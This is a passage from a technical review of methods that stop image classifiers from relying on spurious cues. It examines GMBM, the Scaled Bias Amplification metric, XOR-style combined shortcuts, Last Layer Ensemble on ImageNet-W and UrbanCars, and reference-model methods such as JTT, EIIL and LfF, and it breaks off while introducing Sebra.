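*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) extends BAdd with Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), which weights the attribute vectors separately for each image and adds a fine-tuning stage that discourages the classifier from using them.

In the fusion stage, each attribute has its own encoder, a network that learns to predict that attribute from the image. Write $h=\phi(x)$ for the image's features and $b_j$ for those of encoder $j$. The method measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction and turns these similarities into weights:

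$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{\cos(h,\,b_j)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{\cos(h,\,b_m)}},\qquad h'=h+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j b_j .$$

The last layer classifies $h'$. The extractor, last layer and encoders train together on the classification loss plus 0.2 times the encoders' losses for predicting their attributes. Dwivedi and colleagues intend the attention weights to emphasise whichever shortcut the extractor is currently using.

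In practice the weights can't differ much, because a cosine lies between -1 and 1. With two attributes, each weight stays between 12% and 88%. On coloured digits, the supplement to *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* reports average cosines of 0.48 and 0.58, which give weights of about 47.5% and 52.5%. With weights this close to equal, GMBM's fusion stage is nearly the same as BAdd with each attribute vector halved.

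### GMBM's suppression stage

Dwivedi and colleagues then freeze the encoders and fine-tune the main network on $h$ alone. For each attribute they remove the part of $b_j$ that points along $h$, leaving

$$l_j=b_j-\frac{h^\top b_j}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h .$$

The fine-tuning minimises the usual classification loss $L$ plus a penalty on its slope along these directions:

$$L+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(\nabla_h L\cdot l_j\big)^2,\qquad \lambda=0.01 .$$

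The method penalizes the classifier if moving $h$ slightly along $l_j$ changes the loss. With a linear last layer, $\nabla_h L=W^\top(p-y)$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The penalty therefore disappears when moving along $l_j$ does not change the last layer's output, but it also shrinks when the prediction is confident and correct. In a two-class task, an image classified correctly with 99% probability contributes 1/2,500 as much to the penalty as one at 50%, other things being equal. A penalty of this kind encourages invariance but does not guarantee it, although Dwivedi and colleagues describe the result as provable invariance to all known shortcuts.

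GMBM needs every training image labeled with its class and the value of each attribute. The suppression stage reuses the trained encoders, so it needs no further attribute labels, and the finished classifier runs without labels or encoders. Training takes more compute as the number of attributes grows, because each attribute needs its own network, but the finished classifier stays the same size.

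### Results by dataset

Dwivedi and colleagues tested GMBM on three datasets with two spurious attributes each. In FB-CMNIST, a digit's colour and its background colour both correlate with which digit it is. In CelebA, the task is to classify gender, and the spurious attributes are lipstick and heavy makeup. The task is the same in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Its gender labels are inferred from words such as "man" and "woman" in the captions, and the spurious attributes are the presence of sports or outdoor objects and the presence of kitchen objects.

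| Test | Standard training | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB-CMNIST, colours match in 90% of training images | 82.5 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| FB-CMNIST, 95% | 57.9 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| FB-CMNIST, 99% | 25.5 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| CelebA, lipstick conflicts with the label | 89.1 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| CelebA, makeup conflicts | 84.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| COCO, sports object conflicts | 64.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| COCO, kitchen object conflicts | 67.4 | 83.1 | 83.4 |

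The digit images give the best evidence on joint mitigation. In the test set, each of the two colours matches the digit only 10% of the time, chance level for ten digits. If the colours vary independently, both are misleading in 81% of the test images. In the hardest setting, BAdd gains 44 points over standard training, and GMBM gains another five.

The CelebA and COCO results cover one attribute at a time, so they don't show how accuracy changes when both cues mislead, which is where most of the accuracy loss appeared on UrbanCars. The abstract claims gains in worst-group accuracy, but the result tables contain none. GMBM's gains over BAdd on CelebA, 1.0 to 1.5 points, are also smaller than the differences between laboratories. For a standard classifier, Sarridis and colleagues measured 91.1% on images where lipstick conflicts with the label and 86.7% on images where makeup does, both two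 points higher than Dwivedi and colleagues found.

How much each stage contributes is unclear. The supplement's ablation includes the fusion stage alone, but the seven accuracies in that row are identical to those the main paper reports for BAdd. Independent runs are unlikely to match exactly, so the row probably repeats BAdd's results and can't show what the attention weights add. The supplement also reports fine-tuning with the penalty set to zero. On the digits this reaches 96.0%, 91.3% and 70.7%, against 96.1%, 91.5% and 74.6% for full GMBM. Fine-tuning without the penalty thus achieves nearly the full result except in the 99% setting, where the penalty appears to add about four points, though a close variant of it reaches at most 71.8%.

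The supplement's measurements also conflict with its theory. In theory, the fusion stage gradually makes $h$ orthogonal to every attribute vector, with cosines near zero by the end. The measured average cosines range from 0.48 to 0.70 and hardly change during training. Another test compares the features of images with different colours, where a higher similarity means that colour matters less. In the 99% setting, the similarity is 0.67 after standard training, 0.67 after fusion and 0.77 after suppression. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that fusion mainly affects the last layer. This fits the UrbanCars calculation in one respect. Once the colours' contribution comes from outside $h$, the last layer has less need to use any colour information that $h$ may still contain.

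### Scaled Bias Amplification

Dwivedi and colleagues also propose a metric, Scaled Bias Amplification (SBA), to replace one that Zhao, Andrews and Xiang introduced in *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022). Zhao and colleagues wanted to detect whether a classifier exaggerates the correlations it was trained on. Among images with a given attribute or combination of attributes, their metric compares each class's share of the training labels with its share of the classifier's predictions on test images.

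The comparison fails if the test set is designed without those correlations. In the 99% setting on FB-CMNIST, GMBM is almost three times as accurate as standard training but scores worse on the older metric (26.7 versus 14.5, where lower is meant to be better). A perfect classifier would score badly too, because correct predictions on balanced images differ greatly from the skewed training labels.

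SBA uses only the test set. Let $N_m$ be the number of test images with attribute $m$, and let $\text{act}_{g,m}$ and $\text{pred}_{g,m}$ be the shares of them that belong to class $g$ and that the classifier assigns to $g$. For a set of classes $G$ and a set of attributes $M$,

$$\text{SBA}=\frac{1}{|G|\,|M|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{m\in M}\frac{\lvert\text{pred}_{g,m}-\text{act}_{g,m}\rvert}{\sqrt{N_m+\epsilon}},$$

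where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 400 test images show lipstick, 380 of them on women, and the classifier labels 392 as women. The shares are 95% and 98%, the weight is $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$, and each of the two classes contributes $0.05\times0.03=0.0015$ before averaging.

| Method | COCO | CelebA | FB-CMNIST, 90% | FB-CMNIST, 95% | FB-CMNIST, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
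| Standard training | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| BAdd | 0.15 | 1.39 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| GMBM | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

These values are too large to come straight from the formula. For any attribute, the differences in share add up to at most 2 and the weight is at most 1, so SBA cannot exceed $2/|G|$, or 0.2 for ten digits. Dwivedi and colleagues presumably multiplied by a constant, as Zhao and colleagues multiply their metrics by 100, which would not affect comparisons between methods on the same test set. By this measure, GMBM is no better than BAdd in the hardest digit setting and barely better than standard training on CelebA.

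The weighting also works against its stated purpose of keeping noisy estimates for rare attributes from dominating, because dividing by $\sqrt{N_m}$ gives rare attributes more weight. For an attribute with 25 images instead of 2,500, the weight and the random error in the share are both ten times as large, so noise contributes a hundred times as much. The metric also compares totals, so opposite errors cancel. If a classifier mistakes ten women with lipstick for men and ten men with lipstick for women, SBA for lipstick is zero.

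### When only the combination predicts the label

Suppose that the label is 1 exactly when background and object differ, and that all four combinations are equally common.

| Background | Object | Label |
|---|---|---|
| urban | urban | 0 |
| urban | country | 1 |
| country | urban | 1 |
| country | country | 0 |

Half of the images with an urban background have label 1, and so do half of those with a country background, so the background alone doesn't help predict the label. The same is true of the object, but the two together determine the label. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR). Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use it in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to show how an audit can miss unfairness. Their hypothetical classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else, so it accepts half of all men, women, black people and white people.

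Networks learn from such combinations. Zhao and colleagues grouped digits arbitrarily and whitened corner pixels in the images so that no single pixel was correlated with the groups, but certain pairs of pixels occurred with one group 80% of the time. In the trained network's predictions, this rose to 92% for one such pair and 99% for another, while metrics computed on single pixels were 0.0. Real photographs contain milder cases. In imSitu, a collection of images labelled with activities, pictures of unloading and pictures taken indoors both show mostly men, but pictures of unloading indoors show mostly women.

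BAdd would fail to mitigate the XOR shortcut if each $b_j$ depends only on its own attribute. The supplied score is then a sum of one term for the background and one for the object. In any such sum, the two matching combinations have the same total score as the two differing ones, so the score cannot be high for both differing combinations and low for both matching ones. At best it contributes nothing, and training pushes the extractor toward the shortcut as strongly as standard training does. Sarridis and colleagues count a correlation between the label and a combination of attributes as bias, but adding separate vectors cannot represent the XOR correlation.

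GMBM's definition of a spurious attribute excludes this case. Dwivedi and colleagues call an attribute spurious only if the uncertainty about the label given that attribute, $H(Y\mid B_j)$, is close to zero. Here, that uncertainty is one bit for each attribute, the maximum for two classes, and it falls to zero only when both attributes are known.

The fusion stage would miss the shortcut even with its attention weights, at least for two attributes. If $h$ carries no information about the cues and each encoder represents only its own attribute, whether the fused score passes a given threshold again depends on a sum of one term per attribute. The suppression stage would miss the shortcut too, because the extractor could represent "background and object differ" along a direction at right angles to both $l_j$, and the last layer could use that direction without penalty.

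Both methods could still represent a combination of attributes, because each encoder receives the whole image and its features may contain information about the other attribute as well. In GMBM, the encoders also learn from the classification loss, which would reward them for representing the combination. Neither method ensures that the encoders do so, and neither set of experiments tests it, since every spurious attribute in FB-CMNIST, UrbanCars, CelebA and COCO correlates with the label by itself.

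SBA would not detect the failure either if $M$ contained only single attributes. On a balanced test set where the car body determines the label, a classifier that follows the XOR rule gets half the images wrong, but it assigns each class to exactly half of the images with any given background or object, so SBA is zero. Including combinations in $M$, as Zhao and colleagues do in their metric, would reveal the failure.

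The methods that balance intersection groups would catch the shortcut, because the combinations that rarely occur with a class form small groups. BAdd could also catch it if background and object were combined into one attribute with four values. Ten attributes form 45 such pairs, and covering all of them could still miss patterns that involve three attributes at once.

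## How does an ensemble with one last layer per shortcut work?

A *targeted augmentation* changes a cue that a classifier may rely on, such as the background, while keeping the image's class label. For example, a program can paste each cow onto scenery from another class and keep the label "cow", so that the scenery is no longer a reliable guide to the class. This works without a background label for every image, but it requires a *named shortcut*, meaning one whose type is known in advance, and a way to change that cue without damaging the object.

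Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble (LLE) to combine several targeted augmentations. LLE trains a separate last layer for each augmentation because they expected a single layer to work poorly with the mixture. Their main example of conflicting augmentations involves a shortcut they discovered in ImageNet.

### Three cues in ImageNet

One of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is "carton", or cardboard box. Many of its training images have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of its validation images do. ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognises 48% of the carton validation images, compared with 76% of all validation images.

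To measure reliance on the watermark, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, which adds semi-transparent white Chinese characters to the middle of every validation image. They report two gaps, both of which should be close to zero. The first is the change in accuracy over all classes, which is -26.7 points for ResNet-50. The second, the *carton gap*, is the change for carton images alone. It is positive (+40 for ResNet-50) because the watermark supplies a cue that the network learned to use for that class.

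Both measures have weaknesses. The validation set has only 50 carton images, so each one counts for two points. The gap over all classes partly reflects general damage to the picture. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rises by only 7.6 points, so much of the 26.7-point loss probably comes from other wrong answers. The loss also depends on the wording of the text. The Chinese numerals from one to six cause a loss of 6.1 points, and the English word "shortcut" causes a loss of 6.4. Li and colleagues chose their text partly because it caused a larger loss.

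Other researchers have since adapted the test. *SwordBench* (2026) pairs each of ten ImageNet classes with its own watermark text and tests CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 on these pairs. The results suggest that DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, does not attend to written hints the way the two models trained on captions do.

For the other cues, Li and colleagues used existing tests. Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs repainted in the style of unrelated paintings, which replaces their texture but keeps the shapes. ImageNet-R contains sketches and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. For both, the gap is the change in accuracy from ordinary photographs. ImageNet-9 tests reliance on the background by pasting objects onto new scenes, and its gap is the change in accuracy when the scene comes from a random class instead of the object's own.

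### Why pooled augmentations might conflict

Li and colleagues use one augmentation for each cue in ImageNet. The watermark augmentation overlays random Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters at a random place and size. The texture augmentation is style transfer, the technique used to make Stylized ImageNet. The background augmentation cuts out the object with a segmentation program that needs no human labels. It then pastes the cut-out onto a photograph from another class, after covering that photograph's own object with repeated pieces of the surrounding scenery.

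In their conference slides, Li and colleagues explain that training one classifier on the original images and the edited images from all three augmentations gives poor results, because some augmentations are incompatible with some shortcuts, such as style transfer with the watermark. Style transfer removes the texture of the cardboard but preserves outlines, and a watermark consists almost entirely of outlines. In their examples, large characters remain legible after style transfer, and faint ones on a white background stand out more than before. If a classifier can no longer recognise a carton by its surface, the characters become a relatively better clue. Replacing the background also preserves the watermark, because the watermark lies over the box and the program cuts out both together.

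This conflict should probably be mild once the pool includes the watermark augmentation. Suppose all classes are equally large and the pool contains four versions of each image: the original, a stylised one, one with a new background and one with a random watermark. Even if every original carton image has a watermark, watermarks appear in four versions of each carton image and one version of each image in the other 999 classes. Only 4 of every 1,003 watermarked images, or 0.4%, would then show cartons. A classifier would therefore be unlikely to associate watermarks with cartons, unless stylised watermarks look so different from ordinary ones that it learns them separately.

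### Training one layer per augmentation

LLE uses one feature extractor $\phi$ with $K+1$ last layers (four on ImageNet), one for each of the $K$ named shortcuts and one for unaltered images. Each layer trains only on its own version of the images, so the texture layer gets only stylised images and the watermark layer only images with random watermarks. This resembles domain-independent training, which also has several heads, but in LLE a program creates the conditions, so nobody has to label them.

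A further linear layer, the *shift classifier*, learns to predict which edit an image has undergone. The correct answer is always available because the program chose the edit. For an image $x$ with class $y$ and edit $d$, where $d=0$ means no edit, the description by Li and colleagues corresponds to the loss

$$\ell\big(W_d\,\phi(x)+b_d,\ y\big)+\ell\big(V\,\mathrm{sg}[\phi(x)]+c,\ d\big).$$

The first term trains layer $d$ to recognise the class, and the second trains the shift classifier, which has weights $V$ and $c$. The *stopped gradient*, written $\mathrm{sg}$, passes the features on unchanged but prevents the second loss from altering the extractor. Otherwise the extractor would learn to make the edits easy to tell apart, for instance by representing backgrounds more clearly, which would preserve the information that the classifier should not rely on. This matters only when the extractor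 is being trained, as on UrbanCars, and not in the ImageNet experiments, where it is frozen.

The evidence for this precaution is weak. When Li and colleagues let the gradient through on UrbanCars, the joint gap widened from -5.9 to -7.7 points. Accuracy on images with two uncommon cues fell from 90.8% to 89.6%, a difference of one or two images out of about 125.

### Combining the layers

A test image arrives without any record of how it differs from the training images. LLE therefore runs the shift classifier first and uses its probabilities as weights. Written as a formula, the class scores are

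$$z(x)=\sum_{d=0}^{K}p_d(x)\,\big(W_d\,\phi(x)+b_d\big),\qquad p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(V\phi(x)+c\big),$$

where $p_d(x)$ is the predicted probability of edit $d$, and the softmax function makes the probabilities positive and their sum equal to one.

Take a photograph of a hen with a watermark across it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Layer trained on | Weight $p_d(x)$ | Score for "hen" | Score for "carton" |
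|---|---|---|---|
| original images | 0.10 | 6 | 10 |
| stylised images | 0.05 | 5 | 11 |
| new backgrounds | 0.05 | 6 | 10 |
| random watermarks | 0.80 | 8 | 3 |
| weighted sum | | 7.55 | 4.45 |

Three of the four layers classify the hen as a carton, but the shift classifier detects the watermark and gives most of the weight to the layer that learned to ignore it. With equal weights, "carton" would outscore "hen" by 8.5 to 6.25.

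The ensemble is more expressive than a single last layer only because the shift classifier changes the mixture weights $p_d$ from image to image. If they were the same for every image, the sum would reduce to a single linear layer with weights $\sum_d p_d W_d$.

### Results on ImageNet

The table compares LLE with each augmentation on its own and with two reduced versions of the method. All rows use ResNet-50 with a frozen extractor.

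| Training of the last layer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Watermark gap, all classes | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard training | 76.39 | -25.40 | +30 | -69.43 | -56.22 | -5.19 |
| watermark augmentation | 76.32 | -5.78 | +14 | -69.31 | -56.22 | -5.34 |
| texture augmentation | 75.94 | -25.93 | +36 | -63.99 | -53.24 | -5.66 |
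| background augmentation | 76.03 | -25.01 | +36 | -68.41 | -54.51 | -4.67 |
| all augmentations, one layer | 76.03 | -6.71 | +18 | -66.81 | -52.55 | -5.08 |
| LLE without the shift classifier | 75.82 | -17.77 | +36 | -66.45 | -53.58 | -4.81 |
| LLE | 76.25 | -6.18 | +10 | -61.00 | -54.89 | -3.82 |

(In the ablation, Li and colleagues print -61.20 for LLE on Stylized ImageNet.)

LLE narrows all five gaps relative to standard training and loses only 0.14 points of ordinary accuracy. The single layer trained on all the augmentations together also narrows all five gaps, so pooling the augmentations does not cause a whac-a-mole effect here. On most of the tests, however, each augmentation narrows the gap for its own cue more when used alone than when pooled. The exception is ImageNet-R, where the pooled layer does slightly better than the texture augmentation alone.

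The ensemble helps least with the watermark, which was the main reason to expect a conflict. The gap over all classes shrinks from -6.71 to -6.18, and the carton gap shrinks by four images. This fits the count above, in which random watermarks on every class remove nearly all of the cue's value. Separate layers help more clearly on Stylized ImageNet, by 5.8 points, and on backgrounds, by 1.3 points.

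There is little evidence that style transfer increases reliance on the watermark. The texture augmentation raises the carton gap from +30 to +36, a difference of three images, and widens the gap over all classes by half a point. Background augmentation has the same effect on cartons but slightly narrows the gap over all classes. Li and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained entirely on stylised images, with mixed results. Its carton gap was +52, compared with +40 for the standard network, but it lost 29% of its correct answers to the watermark, compared with 35% for the standard network.

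Without the shift classifier, LLE averages the four layers, three of which were trained without random watermarks, and it loses most of its protection against watermarks.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with features from MAE, a family of networks that first learn to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Each cell gives the gap before and after adding LLE.

| Size of the network | Watermark gap, all classes | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | Background gap |
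|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | -4.60 to -2.48 | +24 to +6 | -65.20 to -58.78 | -47.10 to -44.96 | -4.45 to -3.70 |
| large | -4.36 to -1.74 | +22 to +12 | -62.48 to -56.32 | -36.46 to -34.64 | -3.53 to -2.77 |
| huge | -3.48 to -1.11 | +30 to +28 | -62.29 to -55.69 | -33.15 to -30.95 | -3.24 to -2.35 |

Every gap shrinks, and ordinary accuracy falls by at most 0.11 points. This consistency is better evidence than any single figure, particularly for the small background effect, although all the runs come from one research group. *ImageNet-W*, a software package by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, includes the watermarking function and the trained models, so others can check the evaluation without repeating the training.

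### Shifts that resemble the training edits

The texture augmentation and Stylized ImageNet come from the same style-transfer program, so the texture layer was trained on the kind of image used in the test, and the shift classifier was trained to recognise it. With ResNet-50, LLE narrows the accuracy gap between ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet by 8.4 points, but accuracy on stylised images is still only 15.3%, up from 7.0%.

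ImageNet-R also tests reliance on texture, but its images were made by artists rather than by a program, and here LLE gains only 1.3 points. The single pooled layer gains 3.7, and the plain average of the four layers gains 2.6. Equal weights thus work better on these images than the shift classifier's weights, probably because the classifier doesn't classify a drawing as a change of texture and gives too much weight to the layer for ordinary photographs.

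The results on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of sketches, show the same pattern. LLE narrows the gap from -52.32 to -51.56. Li and colleagues then added a matching last layer for a new augmentation that reduces each photograph to its edges, making it look much like a sketch, and the gap narrowed to -48.25. On ObjectNet, which photographs objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, LLE without the edge augmentation raises accuracy only from 36.1% to 36.7%.

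The edits don't have to match the test images exactly, though. The watermark augmentation uses random characters in random places, which Li and colleagues chose to avoid copying the test, and it still removes most of the watermark gap. LLE seems to need edits that cover the range of changes in the test images. That range is fairly easy to describe for watermarks, but style transfer covers only part of it for texture. Network size matters more than LLE on ImageNet-R. Moving from the base to the huge MAE network narrows that gap by 14 points, and LLE then narrows it by another two.

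### Results on UrbanCars

When the extractor is also trained, LLE reaches 96.7% in-distribution accuracy on UrbanCars. Accuracy falls by 2.1 percentage points when the background is uncommon, 2.7 when the object is, and 5.9 when both are, which leaves it at 90.8% on images with two uncommon cues. Domain-independent training, which uses labels for both cues, does about as well on those images (89.4%) but reaches only 89.0% in distribution.

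LLE does this without shortcut labels on the training images, but on UrbanCars it uses other annotation. Its edits rely on exact outlines of every car and object, which are available because the dataset's makers pasted the cars and objects into the images. Li and colleagues also used shortcut labels on the validation images to decide when to stop training. On ImageNet, they needed neither the outlines nor the shortcut labels.

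The class labels also largely substitute for shortcut labels. For a background edit, the program combines the car and object from an image of one class with the background from an image of the other. Since 95% of backgrounds match the class of their original image, 95% of the new backgrounds don't match the car's class. Object edits work the same way.

| Images | Background matches the car | Object matches the car | Neither matches |
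|---|---|---|---|
| original | 95% | 95% | 0.25% |
| background swapped | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| object swapped | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |

Each swap reverses one cue rather than making it uninformative, and leaves the other cue unchanged. This makes the method unusually well suited to UrbanCars, where background and class are strongly correlated. If only 60% of backgrounds had matched their class, 40% of the swapped backgrounds would still have been the usual kind for the car. The edits also produce more of the rarest images, those in which both cues are misleading. If the three sets are equally large, these images make up 3.25% of the training data, 13 times their original share.

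LLE performs much worse when the extractor is frozen after standard training. The joint gap is -43.3, and accuracy on images with two uncommon cues is 54.0%. The frozen features may not be the cause, since Alavi reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy by refitting the last layer of a standard-trained network on held-out, group-balanced UrbanCars images. LLE instead trains its last layers on images that the extractor has already been trained on, or on edited versions of them, and both cues still help predict the class in each set.

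### A single classifier with accurate edits

Li and colleagues tested LLE against a single pooled layer on ImageNet, where the extractor was frozen. Separate layers may be unnecessary when the extractor can also learn from the edited images. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars with the released code but stored the car, object and background separately so he could swap each one exactly. One ordinary classifier trained on these swaps reached 97.3% in-distribution accuracy, with gaps of -0.5 for the background, -2.1 for the object and +0.5 for both.

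These figures are better than LLE's, but they are not directly comparable, because Alavi's standard classifier already did better than Li and colleagues' on images with two uncommon cues, and his training adds a penalty for different predictions on an image and its edited version. His result still shows that background and object edits need not conflict within one classifier.

Alavi found the same in another experiment, using a version of Waterbirds he built in which both the background and a watermark correlate with the class. Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Editing only the watermark raised it to 85.8%, editing only the background raised it to 93.4%, and editing both raised it to 98.2%.

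Each edit still had a side effect when used alone. Background edits lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and watermark edits lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was. Neither edit made the other cue more conspicuous, whereas style transfer does make watermarks more conspicuous. The losses fit the earlier explanation that a classifier does worse when it stops relying on a cue that happened to be right. A targeted augmentation can therefore widen the gap for another shortcut even if it is compatible with the other augmentations.

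The quality of the edits appears to matter at least as much as the number of last layers. When Alavi replaced the exact swaps on UrbanCars with edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy fell from 94.1% to 72.0%. Across his datasets, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background type.

An edit can also change the labelled object, which makes the label wrong. In the bird experiment, Alavi deliberately put a bird of the wrong class into 5% of the edited images while keeping the old label. This lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was treated. ImageNet's background augmentation has a similar risk when the segmentation program cuts out something other than the labelled object.

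### Two shifts in one image

Each layer of LLE learns from one edit at a time, but a real image may differ from the training data in two ways at once. Suppose the hen in the earlier example has both a watermark and the texture of a painting, and the shift classifier gives each of the corresponding layers a weight of 0.5. With the same scores as before, "hen" gets 6.5 and "carton" gets 7, so LLE predicts "carton". The shift classifier detected both changes, but its weights must sum to one, so the texture layer's mistake counts for half of the result.

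LLE handles the two simultaneous shifts in UrbanCars well, and the reversed cues may be the reason. In the additive model used earlier, the car body adds 2 to the correct class's score, and each cue adds 2.94 if it is helpful or subtracts 2.94 if it is misleading. A layer trained on swapped backgrounds learns the opposite rule for the background, so a misleading background raises the correct class's score.

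| Layer trained on | Score for the right class when both cues mislead |
|---|---|
| original images | 2 - 2.94 - 2.94 = -3.88 |
| swapped backgrounds | 2 + 2.94 - 2.94 = 2 |
| swapped objects | 2 - 2.94 + 2.94 = 2 |

A mixture predicts the correct class whenever it gives the layer for original images less than about a third of the weight, however it divides the rest. This result depends on having two classes and two strongly correlated cues. It would not hold on ImageNet, where a random watermark does not point to any particular wrong class.

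The ImageNet tests change one cue at a time, so they don't measure how well LLE handles a combination. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method, but it includes versions of ImageNet-9 with a random background, a random watermark or both. Running LLE on all three would show whether its weighted sum still classifies images accurately when two cues change and each layer was trained on only one of them. Training a layer on every combination of edits would avoid the problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each new cue.

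LLE also does not protect against shortcuts that nobody has identified. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may even increase reliance on such shortcuts, and they recommend detecting and interpreting the shortcuts in a dataset before choosing the augmentations.

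## Can unnamed shortcuts be inferred from how the classifier learns?

A targeted augmentation only works against a shortcut that someone has named. Another family of methods relies on how a network learns, so it needs neither names nor shortcut labels on the training images. Networks often learn a shortcut early in training, before they have learned much about the object. At that stage they misclassify many bias-conflicting images, so an early network's errors can replace the missing labels.

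JTT ("just train twice") applies this idea most directly. It trains a network for a few epochs (passes through the training images) and records which images the network gets wrong. It then trains a new network with more weight on those images. EIIL ("environment inference for invariant learning") also starts with a briefly trained network, called the *reference model*. It splits the training images into two sets so that the relation between the reference model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them. EIIL then uses the two sets in place of shortcut labels.

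LfF ("learning from failure") trains two networks side by side and makes one of them deliberately biased. The biased network minimises the *generalised cross-entropy* $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the right class and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the usual one. With $q=0.7$, an image at $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual influence and an image at $p=0.1$ only 20%, so the network learns mainly from images it already finds easy. The other network gives each image the weight

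$$w=\frac{L_B}{L_B+L_D},$$

where $L_B$ is the image's loss under the biased network and $L_D$ its loss under the other one. An image with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75.

### One reference model and two shortcuts

Li and colleagues tested these methods on UrbanCars and tracked what a network learns from it under standard training. They compared the network's answers with the true type of the background, the object and the car on the validation set, where neither the background nor the object correlates with the class. After one epoch, the answers matched the background in 82.6% of images, the object in 60.6% and the car in 55.2%, with 50% expected by chance. After two epochs, the match rate had fallen to 71.2% for the background and risen to about 71% for the object and 63.4% for the car.

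These rates can be used to estimate which training images each reference model would get wrong. The table is based on the assumption that each model correctly classifies every image with two usual cues.

| Training images in each class | Number | Errors after one epoch | Errors after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| only background uncommon | 190 | 130 | 59 |
| only object uncommon | 190 | 46 | 59 |
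| both uncommon | 10 | 9 | 8 |

After one epoch, the background is misleading in three quarters of the images the classifier gets wrong, but the object still indicates the right class in 70% of them. Giving these misclassified images more weight therefore counteracts the background but leaves the object useful for prediction, much as using labels for the background alone would.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Accuracy, both cues uncommon |
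|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard training | 97.6 | -15.3 | -11.2 | -69.2 | 28.4 |
| LfF | 97.2 | -11.6 | **-18.4** | -63.2 | 34.0 |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9 | -8.1 | **-13.3** | -40.1 | 55.8 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5 | -4.2 | **-24.7** | -44.9 | 50.6 |
| JTT, two epochs | 94.6 | **-23.3** | -5.3 | -52.1 | 42.5 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5 | **-21.5** | -6.8 | -49.6 | 45.9 |
| DebiAN | 98.0 | -14.9 | -10.5 | -69.0 | 29.0 |

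(Bold figures are wider than under standard training. The last column is the sum of in-distribution accuracy and the joint gap.)

When its reference model is trained for one epoch, EIIL has almost the same single-shortcut gaps as group DRO with only background labels. With two epochs, the pattern reverses and the background gap becomes the larger one. DebiAN trains its reference model jointly with the corrected model instead of stopping it at a fixed point, and its results hardly differ from those of standard training.

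Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the object's growing influence, which makes object labels easier to infer at epoch 2. This can only be part of the explanation. By the estimate above, the errors after two epochs involve both cues equally, so the correction should be even. The background may need more correction than the object, since group DRO left a much wider gap for the background even with exact labels for both cues.

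Stopping the reference model later would not help either. In the earlier additive example, the network still classifies an image correctly when only one cue is misleading, so only the ten images per class with two misleading cues would count as errors. It would still be unclear which cue caused each error.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues applied the same methods to the last layer of a frozen ResNet-50. LfF, JTT and DebiAN changed the gaps by about a point or less, except for the carton gap, which changed by one to three images. EIIL reduced the carton gap from +30 to +24. However, its ordinary accuracy fell from 76.4% to 71.6%, and its watermark gap over all classes widened from -25.4 to -33.5.

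### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No method can identify shortcuts from images and class labels alone without adding an assumption. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shows that when data gathered under several conditions are mixed, a learner cannot in general find the *invariant* features, those whose relation to the label is the same under every condition, without further assumptions or information. Li and colleagues cite this result as a reason for working with named shortcuts.

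For example, suppose photographs come in equal numbers from two cities and contain two cues, shape and scenery, that are independent given the class. Shape indicates the right class in 90% of photographs from each city. Scenery does so in 95% of photographs from one city and 85% from the other. In the combined collection, both cues are right in 81% of photographs, only shape in 9%, only scenery in 9%, and neither in 1%.

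If the roles were swapped, so that scenery was right 90% of the time in every city and shape's reliability varied between cities, the combined collection would have exactly the same percentages. A method that receives only the mixed photographs and their class labels must therefore produce the same classifier in both cases, although the invariant cue is different. Knowing which city each photograph came from would reveal the invariant cue, because one could check which cue's reliability changes between cities.

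JTT, EIIL and LfF infer which cue is spurious by assuming that the network learns it first. If the object were easier to learn, these methods would give extra weight to images in which the object is unclear or atypical, and so teach the network to rely on it less. With several shortcuts, the methods also need all of them to show up in the same set of errors, and this second condition fails on UrbanCars.

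### Ranking images by how easily the network learns them

If a network learns shortcuts one after another, a method could use errors from several points in training instead of one. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) does this to rank the images in each class by *spuriosity*, the share of known or unknown spurious attributes that an image contains. It assumes that images with more of these attributes are easier to learn, and calls this the hardness-spuriosity symmetry.

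In one example, cows are photographed on grass in daylight and camels in the desert at night. A network first separates the two by background. If the images it has learned are then removed from training, it learns to use the lighting. Once the images it learned that way are also removed, it has to learn the animals themselves.

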